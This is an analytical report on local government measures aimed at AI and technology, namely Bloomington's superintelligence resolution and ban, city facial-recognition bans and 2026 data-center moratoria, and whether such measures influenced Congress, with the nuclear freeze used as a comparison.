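Five of the nine council members were new, according to the roll call in Bloomington Common Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026). The new council president, Isak Nti Asare, co-directed a cybersecurity program at Indiana University when he ran for the council in 2023. Rosenbarger and Piedmont-Smith, who had withheld their support in 2023, now voted yes. Rollo had contacted the university's school of informatics this time, and Indiana Public Media's report of the vote mentions no objection from the university.

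The text had changed as well.

| | 2023 draft | 2026 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Hazards of AI | Existential risk of AI |
| Recitals | 11 | 18 |
| Job losses and misinformation | One recital each | Not mentioned |
| Condition for allowing AGI | A guarantee that it aligns with human values and well-being | A guarantee that it poses no extinction risk |
| Appeal to other local governments | None | Added |
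| Result | Withdrawn | Passed 9–0 |

In 2023, Sims asked how AI could be aligned with human values when people had so often been cruel to each other, and Rollo struggled to answer. The new condition avoids the question. But Rollo also dropped the two narrow harms, the kind legislators find easier to write laws about.

The new version also drops an error from the 2023 draft, which credited "researchers from Cornell University" with the claim that GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, was an early form of AGI. The researchers worked at Microsoft and had posted their paper on a website that Cornell hosted.

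How much each change mattered is unclear. Turnover alone could have produced a majority, but it can't explain why Rosenbarger and Piedmont-Smith changed their minds. The most likely reason is news about AI, which was also reaching Congress at the time.

### From a resolution to a ban

In November the council went further, voting 7–0 with two members absent to pass an ordinance prohibiting the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within city limits. The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The radio station also reported that local leaders hoped other cities and higher legislative bodies would follow.

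Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign the ordinance on November 19. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) has her full statement. She doubted the city had the authority to regulate the technology, and she worried that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity. "Passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," she said. She feared the ban would discourage entrepreneurs and researchers from investing in Bloomington, much as the university had feared for its funding in 2023. Under Indiana law, an ordinance that the mayor leaves unsigned counts as vetoed. The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes, and its first chance was on December 2, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026).

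Rollo defended the ban by saying it would not affect anything local businesses or the university were doing, because superintelligence "hasn't yet arrived." For the same reason, the ordinance would have had no one to penalize, so even with its fines it would have been symbolic until somebody built the technology.

### The response outside Bloomington

The coverage that reached readers outside Indiana came in November and was about the ordinance. *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (Smith, 2026) appeared on the conservative site RedState. The Russian state news agency Sputnik wrongly claimed in the headline of a Chinese-language article, *美国布卢明顿市政府禁止使用人工智能* (2026), that Bloomington had banned the use of AI, when the ordinance covered only superintelligence. Indiana's public broadcaster covered the ridicule of the ordinance in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence'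 ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026).

A ban with fines was evidently more newsworthy than a request to Congress, even though the ban would have applied to nobody. But such publicity can hurt the cause if people remember only that the idea was silly. The resolution left little impression even in Bloomington. WBIW reported in November that the June resolution had directed city officials to analyze existential risks, when it had asked federal representatives to do that.

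Local reports do not mention a reply from Indiana's members of Congress, or another council adopting Bloomington's text. This is weak evidence, since a reply might be a form letter that no reporter would mention. The members could also easily stay silent, because the council did not ask for a reply or a meeting, or name a federal bill it wanted them to support.

Other cities' symbolic measures tend to address how the city itself should use AI. In March 2026, two council members in Berkeley, California, proposed a resolution endorsing ten principles, such as putting residents first and defending civil liberties. In *The Berkeley Rule*, Bartlett and Tregub (2026) wanted city staff to consider the principles when planning and overseeing AI systems, and hoped that companies selling to the city would take notice. They also discussed alignment, but their example was a chatbot that might explain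 how to build a weapon, and they did not ask Congress to stop anything. A city council can act on such principles itself, which may make a proposal like Berkeley's more natural for a city.

### The nuclear freeze

The best-known American precedent for Bloomington's approach is the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in western Massachusetts backed the idea that November, and activists set up a national campaign in 1981. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze in March 1982. Ten states held referendums on it that fall, and only Arizona's voters rejected it. By late 1983, roughly 370 city councils, 70 county councils, 440 New England town meetings and one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures had endorsed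 it.

Congress responded within months. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and it failed in the House that August, 204–202. The House passed a version in May 1983, 278–149, but the Senate set the proposal aside that October, 58–40.

The local votes, or the movement behind them, got the freeze onto the federal agenda. Without them, the House probably would not have voted on it twice in nine months. It is less clear that they caused the change between the two House votes, since Democrats gained 26 seats in the election in between.

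The freeze never became law. The House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, later in the same month it passed the freeze. Members could vote for the freeze to please its supporters and then for the missile, which fits Edelman's idea that symbolic acts reassure the public while policy stays the same.

The United States and the Soviet Union later signed treaties that went further than a freeze. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut long-range ones. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit for the change in policy. Others credit the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev or President Ronald Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. The movement had lost much of its strength by 1987, so a direct effect on the treaties is hard to show, but it may have made arms control more attractive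 to Reagan earlier in the decade.

The campaign had several advantages that Bloomington lacks.

| Condition | Nuclear freeze | Resolutions on AI extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| National organization | A national office and local groups promoting one short proposal | Groups known mainly for open letters by experts; Rollo wrote his own text |
| Numbers | Hundreds of councils and town meetings, and voters in nine states | Bloomington, which invited others to join |
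| A bill in Congress | The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, from March 1982 | A bill to ban superintelligence, from September 2026 |
| Public opinion | About 70% support in polls | 64% against building superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, in a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute |

The gap looks smallest in public opinion, but polls probably overstate the strength of support for the AI cause. Americans in 1982 knew that thousands of Soviet warheads existed and could reach them within half an hour. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many people who tell a pollster that companies shouldn't build it may not think about it again that week.

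The AI cause has a federal bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders presented on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Councils could now pass resolutions endorsing a particular bill, as freeze supporters did, but no group is carrying a standard text from town to town. Such an effort would be fairly cheap to organize and would make the AI campaign much more comparable to the freeze.

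### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Statutes can also be symbolic. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as owning property or being sued. Corporations have it, but in 2022 Idaho enacted a law denying it to AI. North Dakota did the same in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and an Ohio legislator proposed a similar law in 2025. The three enacted laws are valid, but they had no immediate effect because nobody in those states was about to grant personhood to an AI system.

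AI may not have been the main target. Idaho's law also denies personhood to "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's also covers bodies of water, land and plants. Some environmentalists want courts to recognize rivers and lakes as legal persons, and AI seems to have been added to laws meant to prevent that. Idaho's and North Dakota's laws list the same four categories in the same order, which suggests that North Dakota's drafters worked from Idaho's text or that both states used the same template.

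The idea of denying rights to AI has spread further than Bloomington's resolution has, probably because it costs companies nothing and few voters want a chatbot to have rights. It puts no pressure on Congress, however, because DeShazo and Freeman's argument depends on companies wanting relief from state rules, and no company needs relief from these.

Congress has enacted nothing similar. Federal appeals courts reached related conclusions after computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register his AI systems as an inventor and an author. They ruled in 2022 that federal patent law requires a human inventor and in 2025 that copyright law requires a human author. The courts based both rulings on the federal statutes, not on the state laws.

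### The case for and against symbolic measures

Supporters of symbolic measures can point out that some locality has to go first. When Volan asked about other localities in 2023, Rollo was at a disadvantage because he had no example to offer. The next council member who proposes such a resolution will be able to cite Bloomington. A unanimous vote also shows members of Congress that local politicians can support a halt to AGI development without splitting their council, which matters to members. Thomson rejected the ordinance but credited it with helping to advance a national conversation.

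Allies can also be local. Rollo went from almost no support to a unanimous vote in three years, and the failed attempt may have helped. As the 2023 debate ended, the council's president told him he had accomplished some of what he wanted just by having the discussion.

The case against resolutions is that members of Congress see them as weak evidence of how much voters care, since a council can pass one without raising a tax. In 2023, a resident told Bloomington's council that resolutions were a waste of time. The council gave the federal government no reason to respond, and the mayor balked as soon as the idea became something the city would have to enforce.

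A resolution can also take the place of more useful work, though that does not seem to have happened here, because Rollo followed his with an ordinance within five months. But the city would have struggled to enforce the ordinance too. Arranging a meeting with the local member of Congress would have been easier and, going by Gollob and Leckrone's survey, probably more effective.

### Applying the four tests

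Bloomington's resolution cannot have brought the idea of dangerous superintelligence to Congress, because Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill on evaluating such risks in September 2025, nine months before the council's vote. The resolution could have influenced Sanders's bill, which came three and a half months after the vote.

The wording does not support that possibility. The council asked for a moratorium on AGI that could end once AGI was guaranteed safe, while Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department, which Bloomington's text does not mention. Even shared wording would be hard to interpret. Sputnik reported that repealing the November ordinance would require a scientific consensus that AI is safe and the consent of 95% of residents. The Future of Life Institute's letter includes looser versions of both conditions,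 scientific consensus and public support, so a federal bill with similar conditions could easily have taken them from the letter.

The local reports quote no member of Congress on Bloomington's resolution. If Indiana's members have mentioned it at all, they most likely did so in a letter to the city clerk.

Sanders would very probably have presented the same bill if Bloomington had never voted. He was already sponsoring a bill to halt data-center construction, and he could read the same expert warnings that Rollo had read. The institute's letter and Anthropic's reported call for a pause were both public long before the council's vote. The resolution may have had more effect inside the city, where it made the ordinance look like a natural next step. But Rollo had wanted action since 2023 and sponsored both measures, so he might have proposed the ordinance anyway.

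## City bans on facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with a database of faces. Police use it mostly to identify suspects caught on camera. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using it. Unlike Bloomington's resolution, this was a law with penalties, and other cities soon copied it. If binding local laws can influence Congress once enough places adopt them, the effect should be visible here.

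### San Francisco's ordinance

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council, first approved the ban on May 14, 2019, and passed a revised text 10–1 on June 4. Mayor London Breed let it become law without her signature. Under the board's *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), no city department could "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it. Without the restriction on information, officers could have asked a neighboring police force to run the search.

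The ordinance covered any automated or partly automated process that helps identify or verify a person by their face, including face unlock on city-owned phones. In December 2019 the board amended the law so that departments could keep such devices if nobody used the feature.

The ban had several other exceptions:

- It did not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.
- The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they needed the technology.
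- A department that received a match without asking for it was in the clear if it logged the fact.

Private companies and residents could still use the software. City departments could use other surveillance tools, such as license-plate readers, if the board approved a policy for them. Knowingly breaking the rules with city-owned equipment became a misdemeanor, and anyone could sue the city to make it comply after giving it 30 days to correct the problem.

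The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, campaigned for San Francisco's ban. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the ban to the false arrest of Denise Green after a license-plate reader misread her plate, though her case did not involve facial recognition. The sponsor, Aaron Peskin, accepted some amendments that the police suggested, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The police had tested the technology but said they stopped in 2017. The ban was probably easier to pass because it took away nothing they were openly using.

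### How far the bans spread

San Francisco modeled its surveillance ordinance on one that Berkeley had adopted in 2018, and added a ban on facial recognition. Within weeks, a Berkeley council member proposed the same ban, according to the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019). Somerville, Massachusetts, had meanwhile become the second city with a ban. The ban's sponsor, Ben Ewen-Campen, said the whole country needed to discuss the issue, according to MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*.

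EFF lists 17 local bans, all from a period of about two years.

| Year | Bans | Places |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Brookline, Northampton |
| 2020 | 9 | Cambridge, Springfield, Boston, Santa Cruz, Portland (Maine), Portland (Oregon), Pittsburgh, Madison, New Orleans |
| 2021 | 2 | Minneapolis, King County (Washington) |

EFF does not claim that its list is complete, and the list still includes New Orleans, which has since reversed its ban. Ten of the 17 places are in Massachusetts or California, so most members of Congress never had a ban in their own state. Few localities have adopted bans since 2021, though Anchorage did in 2023. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 23 local jurisdictions with facial recognition laws, some of which fall short of a ban.

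States preferred to limit police use of facial recognition rather than ban it. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts one state with restrictions in 2017, a dozen in 2022 and 15 by the end of 2024. Montana and Utah require a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies. Maryland allows police use only for listed serious crimes, and seven states forbid an arrest based on a match alone. Two of the 15, Oregon and New Hampshire, only stop police from using it with body cameras.

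Stricter proposals mostly failed. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell the equipment, found that bills to ban or heavily restrict facial recognition had failed in at least 17 states in 2020 and 2021, according to SDM's *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021). But ten of those states are on Laperruque's list of states that had some limit on the technology by the end of 2024.

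### Hearings and bills in Congress

Congress was interested in facial recognition before San Francisco acted. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on police use of the technology in March 2017. In July 2018 the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to people who had been arrested. The Oversight Committee opened a new series of hearings on May 22, 2019, eight days after San Francisco's first vote, but committees usually plan hearings further ahead than that. It held two more by January 2020, and the House Homeland Security Committee held two of its own. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the Oversight Committee, joined its Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, in calling for a pause.

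The main federal proposal, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, was introduced in June 2020. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition and similar tools, such as software that identifies people by their voice or walk. Although its sponsors called it a moratorium, it had no end date, and only another act of Congress could have lifted it. According to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), the bill would also have withheld certain police grants from states and cities that did not adopt a similar ban. This condition would have used federal money to spread the cities' policy to places that had not chosen it.

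Sponsors have introduced the bill four times.

| Introduced | Senators | House members | Party control of House, Senate and White House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 2 | 4 | Democratic, Republican, Republican | Died in committee |
| June 2021 | 5 | 3 | Democratic, Democratic, Democratic | Died in committee |
| March 2023 | 5 | 3 | Republican, Democratic, Democratic | Died in committee |
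| September 2026 | 4 | 9 | Republican, Republican, Republican | Expires in January 2027 |

The latest version would also let people sue over unlawful use and would bar the resulting evidence from court, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). It would set a federal minimum, and states and cities could still write their own rules.

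A narrower measure passed the House in 2020 and again in 2021 as part of the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act. It would have restricted facial recognition on federal officers' body cameras, as Oregon, New Hampshire and California had already done for their own officers' cameras. The bill died in the Senate, mostly because of disagreements over other provisions, such as officers' protection from lawsuits.

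The measures Congress enacted were largely symbolic. *Biometric Technologies and Congress* describes a clause in the defense act for fiscal 2020 that declared discriminatory use of facial recognition "contrary to the values of the United States". The clause also opposed selling the technology to countries that use it to suppress human rights, and ordered a report on how intelligence agencies use it. A later defense act asked an advisory committee to consider whether government use needed more oversight, but neither act stopped agencies from using the technology.

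### The reversals

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, after its police department admitted that it had hidden its use from the city council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). In July 2022 the council let police use it again for criminal investigations, under what supporters called guardrails. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) said that homicide reports over two years were 67% higher than over the previous two, and that the police superintendent had told reporters police needed technology to solve these crimes. It also cited increased lobbying by the companies that make the software.

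Virginia dropped its ban on local police use of facial recognition in July 2022, a year after it took effect. The new law set guidelines that still allowed broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. Vermont kept most of its ban but made an exception for investigating child sex trafficking, according to *Smart Cities* (2023). California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023, after the state senate failed to make it permanent.

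Democrats led some of these retreats. State Senator Scott Surovell, a Democrat, sponsored Virginia's new law. In California, Assemblyman Phil Ting worked with the ACLU on the body-camera ban but later proposed a bill, which the ACLU opposed, to permit some police use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

San Francisco has kept its ban on facial recognition, though voters loosened the city's other surveillance rules in March 2024. The change allows police to use new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

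### What the bans changed

The bans most clearly limited what city departments could buy and openly use, but even those limits were incomplete. The Washington Post found in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had repeatedly asked officers in neighboring towns to run searches for them. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, and none produced a match. The requests appear to have broken the city's ordinance, which protects a department that receives facial recognition information only if it did not ask for it. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reported that police can also get tips from stores that run their own systems. The ACLU criticized New Orleans police for using a private camera network run by a former officer, calling it a way around democratic control.

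The vendors' pauses owed less to the city bans than is often claimed. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon stopped selling the technology to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until Congress passed a law, according to Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020). A year of city bans had produced no such announcements. Companies had been lobbying hard against bans, and New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020) credits the change of tone to the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The city campaigns may still have made a pause an obvious thing to offer. The pauses had limited reach because specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to police.

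City bans on facial recognition do not bind federal agents. Minneapolis banned its police from using the technology in February 2021, but federal agents used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces and search government databases during an immigration crackdown in Minnesota in early 2026, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026). *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also plans to offer a face-scanning app to local police, potentially at more than a thousand agencies. A city's ban would still bind its own officers if they were offered the app, so local laws may matter more in practice than they did in 2019.

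Congress has not restricted this use. In February 2026 four Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban the two main immigration agencies from using the technology and make them delete the data they have collected, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Pramila Jayapal's office. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, removed its internal directive on overseeing the technology, according to Legis1's summary of a May 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service.

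### Why Congress did not follow

Police opposition partly explains why Congress has not restricted facial recognition. Police testified against the state bills, and the federal bill would have put the grants of departments across the country at risk. But police also had influence in the 15 states that passed limits, so their opposition explains the lack of a federal ban better than the lack of any federal limit. Congress did not pass milder bills either. In 2019, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed requiring a warrant for prolonged tracking, and in 2022 Representative Ted Lieu proposed broader limits.

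Party control alone does not explain much either. The moratorium bill failed under a divided Congress and again when Democrats held both chambers and the White House. Republican-led states such as Montana and Utah passed some of the strictest state limits. Immigration enforcement may have made the issue more partisan by 2026, although Legis1 notes that some libertarian-leaning Republicans still favor regulation.

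Fading attention is a more convincing explanation, particularly combined with party control, because the streams in Kingdon's model never came together. In the summer of 2020 the issue was prominent, but Republicans controlled the Senate. By 2021 Democrats controlled both chambers, but the protests had ended, murders had risen, and cities had nearly stopped passing bans.

The design of the city laws probably mattered too. Nearly all of them restricted only government departments, so companies that sold the software lost some customers but did not have to follow 17 sets of rules. Portland, Oregon, was an exception, because it also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Most vendors therefore had little reason to ask Congress for a uniform rule. DeShazo and Freeman expect state and local laws to influence Congress through such requests. The lack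 of a federal law also suited agencies that used the technology, because they could keep using it.

### Applying the four tests

The timing allows for some influence on Congress. San Francisco passed its ban 13 months before the first version of the federal bill, and Boston passed its own the day before the bill was announced. But the House hearings had other origins, and Jayapal first sponsored the bill a year before King County, which includes her Seattle district, passed a ban.

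The federal bill and San Francisco's ordinance both define facial recognition as an "automated or semi-automated process", and both cover the software as well as information obtained from someone else's system. The most likely explanation is a shared template. EFF offers cities a model bill, and both EFF and the ACLU supported the ordinance and the federal bill. City laws may have helped by showing that the template could pass.

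Sponsors gave other reasons for acting. In 2020 they pointed to police dealings with facial recognition companies and to those companies' pauses (Office of Ayanna Pressley, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation*, 2020). In 2026 they cited immigration agents. Members could have learned about the local laws from a report for Congress, *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Finklea and Harris, 2020), which mentioned city and state efforts to limit police use.

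Causes other than the city bans were unusually strong in June 2020. There were large protests over policing, three large companies had just changed course, and news had broken that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a bad match. A bill of some kind was likely even without the city bans. A comparison among senators offers slightly better evidence for local influence. The five who introduced the 2021 bill all came from Massachusetts, Oregon or Vermont, and by then each of those states had limited police use. But they were also among the most liberal members of the Senate, and Markey and Merkley had sponsored the bill before Vermont and Massachusetts passed their state laws. Their voters' politics could easily explain both the state laws and the senators' support for the bill.

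## Local moratoria on data centers

Data centers are warehouses full of computers, and AI companies need enormous ones to train and run their models. In 2026, hundreds of American towns, cities and counties adopted moratoria on building them, usually for a few months or a year. Most of these measures are binding law, like the facial recognition bans, but they restrict private companies instead of police departments and have spread to far more places.

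### Why cities have power over data centers

An AI company can release a chatbot without a city's permission, but it needs local permission to build a data center. States leave most land-use decisions to cities and counties, which control what can be built where through zoning and permits. A large data center also uses a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling, and some cities own the utilities that supply them.

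A moratorium on building usually works by pausing applications. Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers until June 30, 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Officials use the time to write permanent rules. Cleveland's council president said his city wanted to avoid repeating past periods when industry grew faster than local policy, Jordan reported.

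A city's moratorium applies only within its borders, and a state legislature can generally take away the city's power to impose one. Developers who already have their permits can usually go ahead.

### Seattle's one-year freeze

In April 2026, it became public that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's electric utility, about building five large data centers. The centers would have drawn up to 369 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026). Common Dreams reported that this was a third of the city's current demand and that over 98,000 people wrote to the council and mayor to ask for a pause. Two of the companies dropped their plans before any council vote.

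The Seattle City Council passed the freeze 9–0 on June 9, and Mayor Katie Wilson signed it two days later (*Ordinance 127447*, 2026). It stops the city from accepting or approving applications for new data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is roughly 20 megawatts, or about the load of 16,000 homes. The freeze lasts a year, and the council can extend it by six months. Washington State law lets a city impose a freeze like this before holding a public hearing, but allows a full year only if the city adopts a work plan for studying the problem.

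Smaller projects can go ahead. About 30 data centers already operate in Seattle, and each may grow by up to 20 MVA, according to GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI*. If all of them did, they would add about 600 MVA, well over the 369 megawatts that had alarmed residents. That is unlikely to happen in a year, but the allowance shows that the council was targeting very large new buildings, not the city's total computing.

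The freeze also had little direct effect on the biggest AI companies. According to GeekWire, council member Bob Kettle noted that Amazon's data centers are mostly in Oregon and Microsoft's are in Quincy, in central Washington. The Seattle Times opinion piece *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) called the vote symbolic politics with real costs. It quoted council member Debora Juarez, who called the vote "Seattle's position on AI and data centers" and said she would halt both entirely if she could. In the council's press release, however, Juarez said the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers," which is closer to what the ordinance does.

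Some backers saw the freeze as a message to the state legislature. The activist network behind the campaign, Washington AI Resistance, had supported bills on AI and data centers in the 2026 state session, most of which failed. Juarez's office tracked nine such bills, and only one passed. Lauren Redfield, an organizer with the Seattle Democratic Socialists of America, told Common Dreams that strong local opposition would send "a very clear signal to our representatives" before the next session. The network planned to have bills ready for the legislature in 2027. Using a local freeze to put pressure on the legislature is a clear case of venue shopping. Common Dreams is a sympathetic source, since its reporter belongs to three of the groups involved.

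Congress was not the main audience, though one activist hoped Washington's rules could spread as California's car-emission standards had.

### How many places have paused building

Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), published on October 7, gives the latest count of towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or a ban, at nearly 500. The totals kept by news outlets and research firms don't measure quite the same thing. On June 9, The Seattle Times, quoted by Currier (2026), counted more than 70 cities and counties with pauses. Three weeks later, Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 temporary and permanent measures since 2023, and The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gave the same figure. Most of that gap must come from different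 definitions, because local governments did not adopt some 230 measures in three weeks.

The number of local moratoria has still grown. Chang reported that governments had enacted the vast majority of the 300 in 2026, mostly in the Midwest and South. In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans on data centers between June and late October, according to *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026).

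Some of these places have no data center proposals to pause. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, when it had no applications for any. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described a trend of governments setting restrictions before any developer proposes a project. Such a measure is nearly symbolic when it passes, but it could block a developer who applies soon afterward.

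The analysis firm SemiAnalysis checked the moratoria project by project and found that they were likely to delay three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, out of roughly 21 gigawatts planned in the areas the moratoria cover. The delayed capacity equals about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expected to come online nationally in 2027. Most moratoria did not cover a project's site or permit, or did not overlap with its timeline.

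The audit probably understates the overall effect of local opposition. It could not count the plans that companies dropped in Seattle before the vote, and it left out a statewide permit pause in Texas. *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers in the state now have to seek communities' permission, which they rarely needed before.

### New York, Texas and other states

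In 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill for a one-year statewide moratorium on building data centers, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order instead, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). Executive Order 62, signed on July 14, made New York the first state with a statewide pause. For up to a year, it stops new state environmental permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, a threshold two and a half times Seattle's, while the state studies their effects and writes standards.

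By May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. Governor Hochul cited utility bills, water and noise as her reasons for the moratorium, King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. She imposed it by order, so she can change or withdraw it without the legislature.

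Texas is the more surprising case because Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had said in late 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development." On August 3 he ordered a halt to new data centers connecting to the state's grid, and on September 21 he stopped their environmental permits too, until the state had audited their use of power and water, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). He was running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called in July for a ban on new approvals, and she won. By November 18 state regulators had resumed reviewing environmental permits, Scripps News reported in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Hinojosa has pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers*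 (Bickerton, 2026), so the pause may return when she takes office in January.

| Place | When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | June | Applications for new centers above 20 MVA | One year, perhaps 18 months |
| New York State | July | State environmental permits at 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | August | Data-center applications | Four months |
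| Texas | August and September | Grid connections, then environmental permits | Permit reviews resumed by November 18 |
| Memphis | October | New data centers, after an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie | 135 days |

Other states have been slower. Maine's governor vetoed a pause on building, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to copy New York, even though most states had at least one local pause by then.

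### The response in Congress and the White House

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data-center construction. His 2026 bill with Representative Ocasio-Cortez, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would end the halt only when Congress passes a law that protects the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). The bill has no end date, so the ban would continue indefinitely if Congress could not agree on an AI law.

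Few members of Congress supported a national moratorium at first. On July 1 the House Energy and Commerce Committee was not considering one, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). But *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) reported that the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, had endorsed one a week earlier. By late July he was using it mainly as a threat. He said in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) that he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity prices, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if those failed. Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January.

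In July the same committee unanimously approved a much milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, pushed by the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie. It would require states to consider a federal standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. States could reject the standard, so the bill would set neither a minimum nor a maximum for state rules. Congress has used this approach to influence state utility regulators since 1978. On September 16 the House passed a bipartisan bill to make data centers cover these costs, according to *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs* (Merino, 2026). Unless the Senate also passes it, it will expire in January.

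President Trump has also focused on electricity prices. In January 2026 he said technology companies must "pay their own way" for power, and in March several of the largest signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to do so. His administration still wants more data centers built, but it has left local governments room to object. Even in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he sought a federal override that would exempt most data-center rules.

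### The midterm elections

Local ballots in 13 states included at least 50 measures on data centers in 2026. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online election encyclopedia, showing that voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 measures decided by November 4. They either approved a restriction or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged building.

This result is better evidence of strong feeling than a poll, because people had to turn out and vote. It doesn't represent the whole country, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where a data center is already unpopular. But a Gallup survey from March 2026 also found broad opposition, with about seven in ten Americans against building an AI data center in their area. Common Dreams cites a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters thought it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but people can hold that view and still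 welcome a data center nearby.

It is harder to say whether the issue won any seats. Hinojosa campaigned heavily on it and beat the incumbent, Abbott, in Texas, which has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, and Abbott had already adopted a pause, so the candidates differed less on this issue than their slogans suggest.

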